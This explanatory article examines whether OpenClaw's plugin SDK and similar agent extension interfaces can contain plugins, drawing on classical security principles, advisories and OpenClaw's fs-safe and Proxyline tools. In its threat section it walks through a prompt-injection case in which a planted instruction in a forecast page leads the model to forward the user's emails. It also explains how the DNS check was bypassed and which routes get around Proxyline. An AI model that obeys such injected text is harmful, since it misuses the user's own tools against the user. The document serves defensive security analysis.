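# What a public plugin SDK can guarantee about the security of an AI agent

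## What is a plugin SDK, and when is it a security boundary?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer for its user, such as reading files, running commands, sending messages and browsing the web. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write and test software, while OpenClaw, an open-source agent, is a general personal assistant. Outside developers extend all three with plugins, which are installable additions that give an agent new abilities. An agent's makers usually publish an interface for plugins to use. If the interface is code, it is called a software development kit (SDK), and it consists of the functions and types that the makers expect plugins to use when interacting with the agent.

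An interface of this kind can be stable, so that a plugin written in March still works in October. It can also be a barrier that stops a plugin from copying the user's passwords. These properties are separate, so an SDK can be stable for years without blocking anything a plugin tries to do.

### The agent core

An agent is built around a program, the agent core, that runs the model in a loop. The core sends the model a text containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model replies with an answer or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the core carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, repeating this until the model gives a final answer.

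The model only produces text. The core, or code that the core starts, opens files and sends messages. The core therefore holds the things worth stealing: the keys to the model provider, the tokens for the user's mail and chat accounts, and the settings that control which tools may run without the user's approval.

OpenClaw has the most fully documented plugin system of any widely used agent. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger began it in November 2025 as a weekend project, a WhatsApp gateway called Warelay. He later renamed it Clawdbot, but Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected on trademark grounds in January 2026. According to the project's own chronicle, it became Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. The program runs continuously on the user's own machine. It manages email and controls web browsers, and users direct it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or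 Telegram (Fortune, 2026).

Steinberger has since joined OpenAI, and a US non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now looks after the project. When it announced the foundation, OpenClaw promised to keep the code open source, left the technical decisions with Steinberger and listed OpenAI among the major donors. Steinberger wrote on the OpenClaw blog in April 2026 that he built the agent for one trusted person, a technical decision that matters for everything to do with plugins. People who share their agent with others also share its tool access, and he considers this part of the design, not a flaw.

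### Native plugins, MCP servers and skills

A plugin usually comes with a manifest, a data file that describes it and that the core can read without running any of the plugin's code. If the user has enabled the plugin, it then registers what it provides with the core. This may be a tool for the model to call, a hook (a function that the core runs at a set moment, such as just before a tool call) or a background service. OpenClaw's *Plugin internals*, the project's reference on its plugin system, lists registration methods for model providers, chat channels such as Matrix and Microsoft Teams, web search, speech, and image, music and video generation.

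Extensions differ most in where their code runs, if they have any. A native plugin is code that the core loads into its own process. A process is a running program together with its memory and the permissions that the operating system gives it. The plugin shares the core's memory and permissions, so it can call the core's functions directly and quickly.

An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools to an agent over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for the messages between the two. It may run on the user's computer or on a company's remote servers. The core sends the server a tool's name and arguments, and the server sends back a result. The core never loads the server's code. However, a local server that the user starts in the ordinary way runs under the same user account as the core, so the operating system lets it open the same files.

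An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material. When a task needs the skill, the core adds the instructions to the model's input, and the model follows them with the tools it already has. A skill without scripts can affect the machine only through the model.

A plugin can combine these kinds. In *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026), Harald Kirschner, a maintainer of a shared packaging standard for plugins, gives the example of a deployment assistant. Its skill explains how an organisation prepares a release, checks that its service is healthy and rolls back if something breaks. Its MCP server connects the agent to the platform where the release happens. A developer can put both into one package and give it to a colleague who uses a different agent.

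The deployment assistant also shows why "standard interface" is a vague phrase, since it could mean an SDK (code to build against), a protocol (rules for messages) or a package format (rules for files). Kirschner's example uses Agent Plugins 1.0, a package format that dates from August 2026 and comes from representatives of Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel. It specifies where the manifest, the skills folder and the MCP settings go within a directory.

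| | What it fixes | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDK | Functions and types that plugin code calls | OpenClaw's plugin SDK | What else the plugin's code does |
| Protocol | Messages between two programs | MCP | What each program does between messages |
| Package format | Names and places of files | Agent Plugins 1.0 | Installation, permissions, sandboxing, trust in the publisher |

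### Contract and boundary

All three are contracts, agreements among people who intend to cooperate. The core's developers promise to keep each function's name, arguments and meaning the same, and the plugin's author promises to call the functions correctly and return results in the agreed form. If either side makes a mistake, something breaks, and a good contract makes it break early with a clear error message.

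A security boundary is a line that code on one side cannot cross without permission, even if it tries. Unlike a contract, it has to hold without the other party's good faith.

Engineers use the word "boundary" for several things, not all of them related to security. The developers of Cortex, another agent with its own SDK, describe that SDK as serving a "trusted native plugin boundary". This boundary is a stable binary interface, an agreement about how separately compiled pieces of code call one another and lay out their data. It means that a plugin need not depend on any of Cortex's internal code. But Cortex loads the plugin into its own process, and "trusted" here means that safety depends on the user choosing a plugin that deserves trust. Cortex also supports plugins that run as separate processes, which do not need the SDK.

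OpenClaw's maintainers call a plugin an "ownership boundary", meaning that one company's features should sit together in one plugin, which that company can maintain. This boundary doesn't limit what the plugin's code can access.

The term "capability" is even more misleading. In OpenClaw's documentation, a capability is a kind of feature, such as speech or web search, for which the core defines a contract that several plugins can implement. The word has an older meaning in computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability in its glossary as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use the object it names. In a system built on such tickets, a program can reach only the objects for which it holds one. Registering a capability in OpenClaw neither grants a plugin access nor restricts it, so a plugin that registers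 only speech can still read the user's files. OpenClaw's command for listing a plugin's capabilities therefore doesn't show the plugin's permissions.

### The classical conditions

The problem of running a stranger's code alongside your own secrets is much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and it commissioned a panel to work out what that would require. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), focuses on the malicious user, who can write programs and run them on the shared machine to attack the mechanism that is supposed to control him. A plugin author is in much the same position.

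Anderson's panel judged the systems of its time unfit for that threat. The designers had assumed a benign environment where any violation would be an accident, so their controls could contain little beyond accidents and errors. The panel thought that adding security later had little chance of success. It also gave little weight to testing by "tiger teams", groups who try to break in, because when such a team fails, the owner learns only that the system's security is unknown.

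This work produced a remedy called the reference monitor, a component that stands between programs and the things they want to use and allows or refuses each request. Security engineers require that it check every access, with no way for programs to bypass it. It must also be tamper-proof, meaning that the programs it checks cannot alter it, and small and simple enough for people to examine it and satisfy themselves that it works.

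*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes two of the same demands in its design principles. "Complete mediation" means the system must check every access to every object for authority, and "economy of mechanism" means the design should be as small and simple as possible. A third principle, "fail-safe defaults", also applies to plugins. It means a system should start with no access and add permissions, rather than start with full access and list exceptions.

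Their glossary also defines a protected subsystem, a collection of procedures and data in its own domain that outside programs can enter only at designated points. A good plugin interface would be one if it were a security boundary. An SDK supplies the entry points, but whether there is a separate domain behind them depends on how the core runs the plugin, not on how carefully the entry points are designed.

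Saltzer and Schroeder noted that systems without real protection often have many features that prevent mistakes, perhaps enough that any breach is probably deliberate. They still considered it an error to say such systems provide any security, because a mechanism that users can deliberately bypass offers little protection against those who want to. Much of what an SDK does for its users is mistake prevention in this sense.

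The conditions also determine how much code people have to trust. The trusted computing base of a system is all the code that must behave well for the system to be secure. A plugin is outside that base if the core runs it behind a working reference monitor, but part of it if the core loads it into its own process. Steinberger wrote in April 2026 that OpenClaw's developers had moved functions out of the core and into plugins, and he listed a smaller attack surface and a clearer trust boundary among the benefits. Users who don't install those plugins get these benefits because they no longer run the code. But a user who installs one as a native plugin runs the same code in the same process as before, so the trusted computing base has not shrunk.

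### A test for containment

A simple test follows from these conditions. Let *G* be the access that an SDK offers a plugin: every operation the plugin can request through it, and every piece of data the core hands over. Let *R* be everything that the plugin's code can reach while it runs, by any route. *R* is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder call a domain, the set of objects that a party can directly access at a given moment. Then the SDK limits the plugin only if

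*R* ⊆ *G*,

that is, only if everything the plugin can reach is something the SDK offers. Whatever lies in *R* but outside *G* is access that no check inside the SDK can govern, because the plugin does not have to go through the SDK to use it.

Suppose an SDK offers a weather plugin one function, which takes the name of a place and returns a forecast, so *G* contains only forecasts. Suppose also that the core loads the plugin into its own process, as OpenClaw does with native plugins, and runs with the ordinary rights of the user's account. Without going through the SDK, the plugin can use the programming language's own file functions to open the file where the core keeps its keys, and its network functions to send that file elsewhere. The containment fails because *R* includes the core's memory and most of what the user's account can access.

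The core's developers might tighten the function so that it rejects anything that is not a real place and logs each call. This check would run whenever the plugin requested a forecast but not when it opened a file, so it fails the requirement that every access be checked. It probably fails the requirement of tamper-proofing too, since code in the same process can often replace the function or edit the log. And to verify that the plugin stays within its limits, someone would have to read it and every other plugin in the process.

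The SDK's designers choose *G*, but the operating system, the process and the language runtime determine *R*, which changes only when somebody changes the conditions under which the code runs. Deleting a function from an SDK shrinks *G* but leaves a native plugin's *R* unchanged. If the core instead ran the weather plugin in an environment where it could only send forecast requests, *R* would shrink to match *G*, and the check inside the function would begin to matter.

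Containment is necessary for a meaningful limit, but it is not enough, because what *G* contains also matters. If an SDK offers a function that runs any command the plugin supplies, *G* already includes nearly everything on the machine, so *R* ⊆ *G* is true but protects nobody. Even the forecast function can leak a little, because a plugin can encode information in the place names it sends. That hardly matters while the plugin has no sensitive information, but it matters more if the core passes the plugin the whole conversation along with the name of the town.

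An SDK can make bad plugins easier to notice even if it fails this test. Most authors use the SDK because it is convenient, and a reviewer who sees a weather plugin opening files has good reason to look twice. But this depends on authors cooperating and somebody looking, and neither limits what the code can do once it runs. Anderson's panel took a similarly strict view, calling computer security a matter of completeness rather than degree.

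According to Steinberger, OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, of which the maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. His list of typical false alarms included reports that amounted to "plugins execute code". By the containment test, the people who sent those had seen something real, since a native plugin can reach more than the SDK offers. The maintainers could also fairly close the reports, because they had never promised containment. Their documentation puts native plugins at the same level of trust as the core. A user who has read only the SDK's function list may still be surprised by how much a plugin can reach.

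### Four ways for a plugin to do harm

How much a failed test matters depends on what goes wrong, and the weather plugin can go wrong in four ways.

A *hostile author* writes the plugin in order to steal. Its forecasts may be accurate, since that keeps the plugin installed. This author has no reason to stay within *G*, so only *R* matters, and the SDK's types, documentation and version promises make no difference.

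A *careless author* means well and makes mistakes. Many of these happen while using the SDK as intended, such as returning a result in the wrong format or registering a tool under a name that another plugin has taken. The core can catch those, so a contract helps even without containment. It cannot catch an error in the plugin's own code, such as building a system command from the place name in a way that lets an outsider add a command of their own. The outsider can then reach whatever the plugin could, so the size of *R* determines how much harm the mistake can do.

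The third case is a *good plugin that someone later hijacks*. An attacker takes over the author's publishing account or poisons a release of a library the plugin uses, and the next update delivers malicious code to people who had reasonably trusted the earlier version. The technical result is the same as with a hostile author, but the plugin was still clean when it was installed, so inspecting it then would have found nothing.

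The last is a *harmless plugin through which someone else's text misleads the model*, which differs in kind from the others. The plugin's code does exactly what its author promised, and the core may have confined it perfectly, so that *R* ⊆ *G* holds. But the forecast comes from a website, and someone has added an instruction to the page to forward the user's latest emails to a certain address. The plugin returns the text, the core passes it to the model, and the model may follow the instruction, using the mail tool that the core provides for the user's own requests. This is prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that makes it follow someone other than its user. When Steinberger introduced the name OpenClaw in January 2026, he described prompt injection as a problem that the whole industry had yet to solve.

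In this last case, the plugin accessed only what it was allowed to. The core did the damage, using its own access in the user's name. Anderson's panel addressed a related problem in 1972, when it wrote that security controls must also govern the operating system's own parts whenever they act on a user's behalf.

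## What does OpenClaw's plugin SDK enforce, and what does it leave to trust?

OpenClaw loads native plugins into the Gateway, its long-running core process, so they fail the containment test by design. The core still checks plugins in many ways, mostly before their code runs. According to the project's guide, *Plugin load pipeline and registry*, the core first finds candidate plugins, reads their manifests, rejects unsafe candidates and uses the user's settings to decide which to enable. It then loads the enabled plugins' code, calls each one's `register` function and passes the results to the rest of the program.

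### Installation and discovery

Installing a plugin can be dangerous even before OpenClaw's core finds it. *Tool and agent permissions*, a page of OpenClaw's security documentation, warns that installing or updating a plugin runs executable code. The installer shows a warning when a plugin comes from a new source other than the official catalogue or ClawHub, the project's marketplace. A script that installs plugins unattended must pass a `--force` flag to get past this warning.

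OpenClaw has no built-in check that blocks dangerous code at this stage. The operator (the person who runs the Gateway) can supply one through the `security.installPolicy` setting. It names a local command that the installer runs after fetching the files and before continuing the installation. The command returns allow, warn or block, and `--force` does not override a block. This can stop a hostile plugin completely if the command recognises it.

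At startup the core looks for plugins in the configured folders, in the agent's workspaces and among those that ship with OpenClaw, which the project calls bundled. It rejects a plugin if the entry file, the first file to run, lies outside the plugin's own folder, if every account on the computer can write to that folder, or if the plugin's files belong to anyone except the current user or the administrator. The ownership rule does not apply to bundled plugins.

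These rules protect against another account on the same computer planting a plugin or editing an existing one, a local version of the hijacked plugin. They also catch careless packaging. Some installations through npm, the main package registry for JavaScript, leave folders that anyone can write to, and the core tries to repair the permissions of bundled plugins before checking them again. But a hostile author's plugin or a poisoned update passes the checks easily, because the files belong to the user who installed them.

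### The manifest

The core uses a plugin's manifest to identify the plugin, find the channels and skills it declares, and check the user's settings against a schema, the author's description of which settings are valid. A typo in the settings therefore produces a clear message before any of the plugin's code runs. Relying on the manifest mostly helps careless authors and their users. It also gives some protection against a hostile author, since the core can show a disabled plugin in a menu without running it.

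According to OpenClaw's architecture reference, the core may load "trusted plugin entry code" to list what a plugin offers without activating it. Loading a JavaScript module runs its top-level code, so the plugin author's code has a chance to act before the core uses any of the plugin's tools.

The plugin's author also writes the manifest, and the core checks only some of it against what the code does. For example, when a plugin's setup code runs, the core rejects any model provider that the code registers but the manifest does not declare. The core makes no such check on the files that the code opens or the addresses it contacts.

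### Enablement

The core next decides which plugins to enable. The user can switch all plugins off, allow or deny particular ones, and choose which plugin fills a role that only one can hold, such as the agent's memory. Hostile code can't do anything if it never loads, so the core has the most power over a hostile author at this step.

The main control is an allowlist, `plugins.allow`, which contains the ids of the plugins that may load. The OpenClaw maintainers point out that the list neither verifies where a plugin came from nor chooses between two copies with the same id. However, if the user asks the agent to work in a folder copied from the internet, and the folder contains a plugin with the same id as a bundled one, the core does not let the copy replace the bundled plugin merely because the user has allowed that id.

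The allowlist keeps out plugins the user never chose, but it doesn't help when an attacker hijacks a plugin the user chose, because a malicious update keeps the same id. If the core has to wait for the user's consent, it inspects the plugin again afterwards, so that approval of the earlier version's capabilities doesn't carry over to files that changed while the user was deciding.

The core is also designed to load only what it needs. For some requests, it works out a list of the plugins that should be active. If the list is empty, it loads none instead of every plugin it can find. This is a small example of what Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults, although its purpose is largely speed.

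### Loading and registration

For most plugins from outside the project, the core copies the files into a private folder and runs the copy. The installer also records digests, which are short fingerprints of the files' contents. If somebody edits the installed files while the Gateway is running, the edit normally takes effect only at the next reload. The maintainers describe some gaps, such as files that a plugin first requests later, which can include recent edits. The copy prevents a plugin from running a mix of two versions, which helps a careless author. If the installed release was already malicious, the core still copies and fingerprints it.

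The core then loads the code into its own process. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, native plugins "are not sandboxed", a bug in one can crash the Gateway, and a malicious one amounts to arbitrary code execution, meaning an attacker can run any code they like. From this point on, the core governs only what a plugin does through the SDK.

Registration is the step that depends most on the SDK. The core calls the plugin's `register` function and passes it an `api` object, whose methods the plugin uses to add tools, hooks, chat channels or model providers to a central registry. Other parts of the core read the registry and never deal with the plugin's modules directly, so adding a new kind of chat channel does not require special code for each vendor.

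The registry checks each registration as it arrives. If two plugins register a model provider under the same id, or a registration has the wrong form, the core reports a specific error. A plugin that took over the id of the user's model provider would receive the user's conversations. The duplicate check catches accidental clashes and stops a hostile author from doing this through the SDK. But the same author could bypass the registry and replace JavaScript's global network function with one that copies each request before sending it on.

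According to OpenClaw's guide, plugins "do not directly mutate random core globals", the variables that the whole program shares. This describes how a well-behaved plugin works, but nothing inside the process enforces it.

The maintainers also run automated tests on bundled plugins, which record what each plugin registers and compare it with what the plugin is supposed to own. These tests cover only the project's own code, so outside developers have to write similar tests for their plugins, and users have no assurance that they did.

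### Failed and removed plugins

If a plugin's registration fails, the core removes whatever the plugin had already added to the registry. The failure still appears in the diagnostics, and healthy plugins keep working. Without this rollback, a plugin that registered two tools and then crashed could leave the model with tools that had no working code behind them.

Rollback undoes a failed plugin's changes to the registry, but not anything it did outside the registry. Suppose a hostile weather plugin reads the file of keys, sends it to an outside server and then deliberately throws an error. The core would withdraw the plugin's forecast tool and list the plugin as failed. The user might conclude that the plugin had never worked, even though it had already stolen the keys.

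Reloading works similarly. When the user replaces a running plugin, the core prepares the new version before publishing it, and if the replacement fails, it tries to restore the previous code and settings. This protects users from a broken update but not from a hijacked plugin whose malicious update works, because only a failure triggers the recovery.

When a user removes a plugin, the core stops accepting the plugin's registered calls and runs its cleanup functions. However, OpenClaw's maintainers write that the core does not automatically close resources the plugin created for itself, and that Node, the JavaScript runtime OpenClaw uses, keeps some loaded modules until the process ends. A timer or network connection that a hostile plugin started could therefore keep running after the plugin is removed. A user who discovers such a plugin should restart the Gateway and replace any keys the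 plugin could have read.

### The security policy

A March 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* on a third-party code host places plugins in the Gateway's trusted computing base. Installing or enabling a plugin gives it the same trust as any other code on the machine, so the maintainers expect that it may read files and run commands. Under the policy's rules, someone reporting a vulnerability must show that an attacker got past a boundary, and a malicious plugin that misbehaves after the user installs it does not qualify. The project's current documentation also describes plugins as trusted code inside the process.

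| Reported behaviour | Treatment under the policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An installed plugin reads private files or runs commands | Closed | The user trusted the plugin by installing it |
| A plugin loads without authentication | Counts as a vulnerability | It got past the control on loading |
| A plugin loads although the allowlist excludes it | Counts as a vulnerability | It got past the user's decision |
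| Injected text leads the model to misuse a tool it may use | Closed | The attack crossed no boundary |
| Injected text leads to an escape from the sandbox | Counts as a vulnerability | The sandbox is a boundary |
| Someone who can already edit OpenClaw's settings uses them to do harm | Closed | That person already counts as a trusted operator |

These rules let a security researcher tell in advance which findings the project will fix. Their weak point is the advice that users install only plugins they trust. Most users cannot read a plugin's code, and a user who trusted a plugin's author last month has no good way to notice that someone else now controls the author's account.

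According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, each Gateway supports one trust boundary, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. Users who don't trust each other need separate Gateways, preferably under separate system accounts. A plugin that one team member installs on a shared Gateway can therefore access everyone's conversations, and OpenClaw would not regard this as a flaw.

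The maintainers trust the model less than they trust plugins. They assume hostile text can manipulate it, so they limit what it can change. In May, OSV (2026), a public database of software vulnerabilities, published an advisory about a tool that let the model edit the Gateway's saved settings. The maintainers rated the flaw high severity and restricted the tool to a narrow set of settings, mostly for prompts and models. According to the current OpenClaw documentation, the tool can no longer write settings at all. A native plugin can still rewrite the settings file because it has the same rights as the core.

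OpenClaw's tool sandbox does not isolate native plugins. It runs the model's tools in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of the file system, but native plugins run inside the Gateway, which stays on the host. The operator can instead run the whole Gateway in a container, which protects the rest of the machine from a hostile plugin. The plugin would still share that container with the core and any keys the core holds there.

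### Two advisories

OpenClaw's maintainers treat a plugin's ability to run system commands as part of the trust they give it. GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (early 2026) covers `runCommandWithTimeout`, an SDK function that lets a plugin run a system command, and records a clarification of the trust boundary. Vulners' copy of the advisory explains that plugins already have the same system privileges as the OpenClaw process.

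In the containment test, this function makes *G*, the access the SDK offers, almost as large as *R*, the access the plugin really has. Deleting it would not confine a plugin, because Node has its own functions for starting programs. The advisory nevertheless has a severity score of 5.3 out of 10 and lists 2026.2.19 as the fixed version. A company whose scanning software flags older versions may upgrade and believe it has fixed the vulnerability, but a hostile plugin can run commands as easily as before.

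The other advisory describes a real mistake in the core. OSV's *OpenClaw has a Path Traversal in Plugin Installation* (2026) affects versions from 2026.1.20 up to, but not including, 2026.2.1. To choose a new plugin's folder, the installer removed the publisher's prefix from the package's name and added the rest to the path of the extensions folder. An attacker could name a package `@malicious/..`, which becomes `..` without its prefix. In a file path, `..` means "the folder above", so the installer would write the plugin's files to OpenClaw's state folder, `~/.openclaw`, and could overwrite what was there. On Windows, the installer also failed to remove backslashes from the name, so an attacker might reach beyond that folder.

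The maintainers fixed the flaw by validating plugin ids and checking that the final path stays inside the extensions folder. They rated it high severity but noted that an attacker first had to persuade someone to install the package.

This counts as a vulnerability, even though a hostile plugin can write to any of the user's files once it runs, because it could be exploited during installation. Someone who installs a package has agreed to let the installer put its files in one folder, and may not yet have enabled the plugin. The state folder contains the Gateway's main settings file, and OpenClaw treats anyone who can change that file as a trusted operator. A package with the right name might therefore have given its author an operator's power before the plugin ran. The fix restores the user's chance to decide whether to trust the plugin, though it makes little difference to someone who would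 have enabled it anyway.

This also helps in interpreting the project's advisory counts. By Steinberger's figures, the maintainers closed about 57 per cent of the 1,309 reports as invalid. He wrote on the OpenClaw blog that, of the 109 reports that claimed critical severity, they had published 14 and closed 95. He called the security policy a triage tool for separating real boundary violations from the agent's normal behaviour.

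The figures come from the project itself, and the maintainers who rejected the reports also decided what counts as a boundary. The totals therefore don't show whether the high rejection rate reflects poor reports, as Steinberger argues, or a policy of expecting users to accept risks that outsiders consider flaws. A published advisory also doesn't always mean that the maintainers found a hole, as the one about running commands shows. Steinberger does acknowledge real bugs, including authentication faults, sandbox escapes and mistakes in how OpenClaw handled approvals.

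### Does a smaller core make OpenClaw safer?

Steinberger also argued for moving functions out of the core and into plugins because this shortens the dependency tree. A program's dependency tree is all the code from other developers that it needs, including whatever that code needs in turn. He said a poisoned package in the tree now has fewer ways to reach a user.

Moving code from the core into separate plugins reduces the risk for users who don't install them. Suppose the core contains the code for ten chat services, and the maintainers move each into its own plugin. A user who only needs Telegram installs one plugin and avoids the code and dependencies of the other nine. An attacker who poisons a library that only the Slack plugin uses can no longer reach her through it. The benefit is smaller if the plugins are bundled with the core, because their files still arrive with every release,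 although code that the core never loads is much harder to attack.

The Telegram code that a user installs still runs in the core's process and brings its dependencies with it. The reduction is therefore roughly the code that moved out of the core minus the code that the user adds back.

Steinberger also claimed "a clearer trust boundary", which is harder to accept. According to OpenClaw's own documentation, a loaded native plugin has the same process-level trust boundary as the core, so an attacker still has to cross the same boundary, the edge of the process. Moving code into plugins does make its ownership clearer, because a reviewer can see which files belong to Slack support and who maintains them. Users also now have to choose the Slack plugin before running it, instead of getting it through a hidden default.

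The move may increase the number of people a user has to trust. OpenClaw's maintainers want a single plugin to hold all the code that connects the agent to one company's services. If that company publishes the plugin from its own account, an attacker who takes over the account gets into the Gateway without going through the project's release process. OpenClaw now scripts its releases and requires a sign-off for each, according to Steinberger, but an outside publisher may do neither. Whether the added risk outweighs the benefit of running less code depends mostly on how many plugins the user installs and who publishes them.

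### fs-safe and Proxyline

OpenClaw's developers have also built tools that catch mistakes after a plugin starts running. In a May 2026 post about its security plans, OpenClaw described two of them, fs-safe for files and Proxyline for network traffic.

fs-safe is a library of file operations that stay within a chosen folder. Programs often build a file path from a piece of outside text, and that text can lead somewhere unexpected. A weather plugin might save each forecast under the name of the town, for example, and someone could supply a "town" called `../../openclaw.json`. An ordinary write would follow the path out of the plugin's folder and might overwrite the agent's settings. With fs-safe the write fails. The library also guards against symbolic links (files that point to another location), absolute paths, and archives that unpack themselves into the wrong place.

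OpenClaw's own installer mishandled the package called `@malicious/..` in a similar way, which suggests that experienced developers need help too. The project offers fs-safe so that plugin authors don't have to write the checks themselves. It helps careless authors, and it can limit the damage when misleading text causes the model to pass a strange path to a well-written plugin.

According to the post, fs-safe "is not a sandbox". A plugin that may run shell commands can still use them to change any file, and its author can call Node's ordinary file functions instead of fs-safe. The developers want fs-safe to become the expected pattern on ClawHub, where avoiding it would count against a plugin's trust rating. A lower rating would make a hostile author look slightly more suspicious, but it would not stop the plugin's code from running as before. The developers were also moving the agent's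 own records from loose files into a database, which removes many file operations that could go wrong.

Proxyline deals with server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a program to contact an address that the attacker cannot reach directly. On a cloud server, a typical target is the metadata service, an internal address that may return the server's credentials. An agent fetches addresses supplied by strangers far more often than most web services do, because reading links is part of its job.

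OpenClaw's developers first tried checking each URL before fetching it, but attackers could get around the check. A program has to translate a name such as example.com into a numerical address before connecting, and the check and the fetch each did this separately. An attacker who controls the name can return a harmless public address for the check and then the address of the metadata service for the fetch.

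Proxyline moves the check to the moment of connection. It changes the networking functions for the whole Node process so that traffic goes to a proxy, a separate program that forwards requests and can refuse them. The proxy can check the address that the connection will actually use and block it if it is internal. Proxyline only routes the traffic, and the proxy enforces the rules. The command `openclaw proxy validate` tests this setup by trying to reach a public site, which should work, and a decoy address on the local machine, which should fail.

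Because Proxyline applies to the whole process, it should cover a plugin's ordinary network calls even if the plugin's author doesn't know about it. It therefore comes closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation than fs-safe does, which protects only the code that uses it. But the developers list several ways around Proxyline, including raw network sockets, compiled modules and separate programs that are not part of OpenClaw. A hostile plugin can use any of these, since it runs in the process that Proxyline is meant to control.

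A hostile author may not need them. The rules in the post mainly block internal addresses, while a thief would normally send stolen keys to an ordinary public server. The proxy could let that request through unless the operator configures it to allow only a short list of destinations. It does log where traffic goes, so an operator who reads the logs might notice a weather plugin contacting an address unrelated to weather.

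## How do developers rely on a plugin SDK?

Plugin developers mainly want an SDK to keep their plugins working when the core changes. *OpenClaw Deep Dive (4)*, WonderLab's tutorial for plugin developers, gives the example of a developer in Vietnam who wants to connect OpenClaw to the messaging service Zalo. If the Zalo plugin imports its types from a file inside the core, it breaks as soon as the maintainers move that file. If it imports them from the path `openclaw/plugin-sdk`, the maintainers can rearrange the core without breaking the plugin, provided that the path still leads to the same functions.

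The path resolves to the SDK of whichever core is running, so the author doesn't bundle a copy with the plugin. When a user upgrades OpenClaw, every native plugin gets the new SDK at once, including its fixes and any breaking changes.

WonderLab's summary describes `openclaw/plugin-sdk` as a fixed path that protects extensions from internal changes. In July 2026 the maintainers removed that path, according to OpenClaw's *Removed surfaces and replacements*. Code copied from the tutorial now has to import from one of the SDK's narrower paths.

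### Public, private and deprecated paths

The old path was a "barrel", a module that re-exports functions from many other modules. The current version of OpenClaw's *Plugin SDK migration* gives three reasons for dropping it. Importing one helper loaded dozens of unrelated modules, which slowed startup. The barrel also made circular imports easy to create. Plugin developers could not tell which exports were stable and which were internal.

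The SDK now consists of many small modules, such as `openclaw/plugin-sdk/plugin-entry` for defining a plugin. OpenClaw's *Plugin SDK subpaths* lists the four files that determine which modules are public. One lists every module the build compiles, another the private modules, and a third the deprecated modules, which the maintainers keep only for a limited time. The fourth derives the public and private exports. Automated checks reject any bundled plugin that imports a deprecated module, so the project's own plugins must stop using these modules before third-party plugins have to.

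Third-party plugins can import some of OpenClaw's private modules. The maintainers leave private modules out of the typed SDK, so an author's editor and compiler have no type information for them. But some official plugins that OpenClaw publishes separately need certain private modules at run time, so the package still contains those modules as plain JavaScript. The migration guide warns that "Not every SDK build entrypoint is a public plugin API", and an earlier OpenClaw reference page notes that some exported helpers exist only for maintaining bundled plugins. An author who can import a function today therefore can't assume that it will remain available.

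OpenClaw's *Compatibility policy and records* sets out the steps for replacing a public function. The maintainers add the new function, keep the old one working through an adapter, and make the old one emit a warning that names its replacement. They test both versions, document the change, and remove the old function only after an announced period. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin compatibility*, a registry in the core records each case with a code, an owner and a status, which goes from active to deprecated, then removal-pending, then removed.

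The largest current migration replaces functions that read and write OpenClaw's database on the Gateway's main thread, where a slow read can delay other work. The new functions run in separate workers, and plugins have to wait for the result. The old functions work until 31 December 2026, and the first stable release of January 2027 removes them without a new major version of the SDK. Many software projects reserve breaking changes for major versions, so a plugin author who checks only for new major versions will miss this change.

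The policy has changed. A May 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Plugin SDK migration* said that removals would usually come in a major release and that ordinary minor releases should not break existing plugins. The current policy refers instead to a "designated ordinary stable release".

The maintainers also sometimes break the order. They approved three immediate changes to how plugins deal with running sessions, with no period of overlap. In early October 2026 they removed 14 exports that had shipped in version 2026.9.8, without a notice period. They recorded the removals only on 7 October, when they introduced a check for this kind of mistake. The registry now gives each of the 14 a `removeAfter` date one day before the removal. For ordinary records, OpenClaw describes that date as the earliest time to review a removal, and reaching it does not by itself permit the removal.

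### One migration, step by step

`openclaw/plugin-sdk/config-runtime` was a barrel for everything to do with settings. In May it still worked, with warnings for its functions that loaded and wrote settings directly. The maintainers removed it on 30 September 2026. Suppose that the weather plugin from earlier used it to save the user's home town:

```ts
// Before
import { loadConfig, writeConfigFile } from "openclaw/plugin-sdk/config-runtime";

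const config = loadConfig();
config.plugins.entries.weather.config.town = "Graz";
await writeConfigFile(config);

// After
await api.runtime.config.mutateConfigFile({
  afterWrite: { mode: "auto" },
  mutate(draft) {
    draft.plugins.entries.weather.config.town = "Graz";
  },
});
```

The old version loads all the settings, changes one and writes everything back. If another part of the Gateway saves a change in between, the plugin overwrites it. The new function makes the change as a single transaction. It also requires the developer to choose what happens afterwards: `auto` leaves that to the core, `restart` asks for a clean restart, and `none` means the plugin will handle the consequences itself.

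OpenClaw's *How to migrate a plugin* describes `api.pluginConfig`, which contains the plugin's own settings as they were when the core registered it. If a weather plugin reads the town only from this value, it will still report the weather in Graz after the user changes the town to Linz. The forecast tool should instead read the current settings through `ctx.getRuntimeConfig()` each time it runs. A developer who only swaps one import for another could introduce this bug without seeing an error.

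If the plugin also uses OpenClaw's type for the settings file, the author imports that type from `config-contracts`. The author then searches the code for other uses of `config-runtime`, builds the plugin and runs the tests. Some functions, including the old checks for dangerous names, have no complete public replacement. For these, the guide tells authors to write their own version or ask for a new public function, and not to import the private one.

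Plugin developers who migrated promptly had to redo some of the work. The May guide listed nine narrow replacements for `config-runtime`. It recommended `config-types` for types, but the guide now names `config-contracts` instead. It recommended `plugin-config-runtime` for a plugin's own settings, but the maintainers have since deprecated that module. The module it listed for table formatting is now private.

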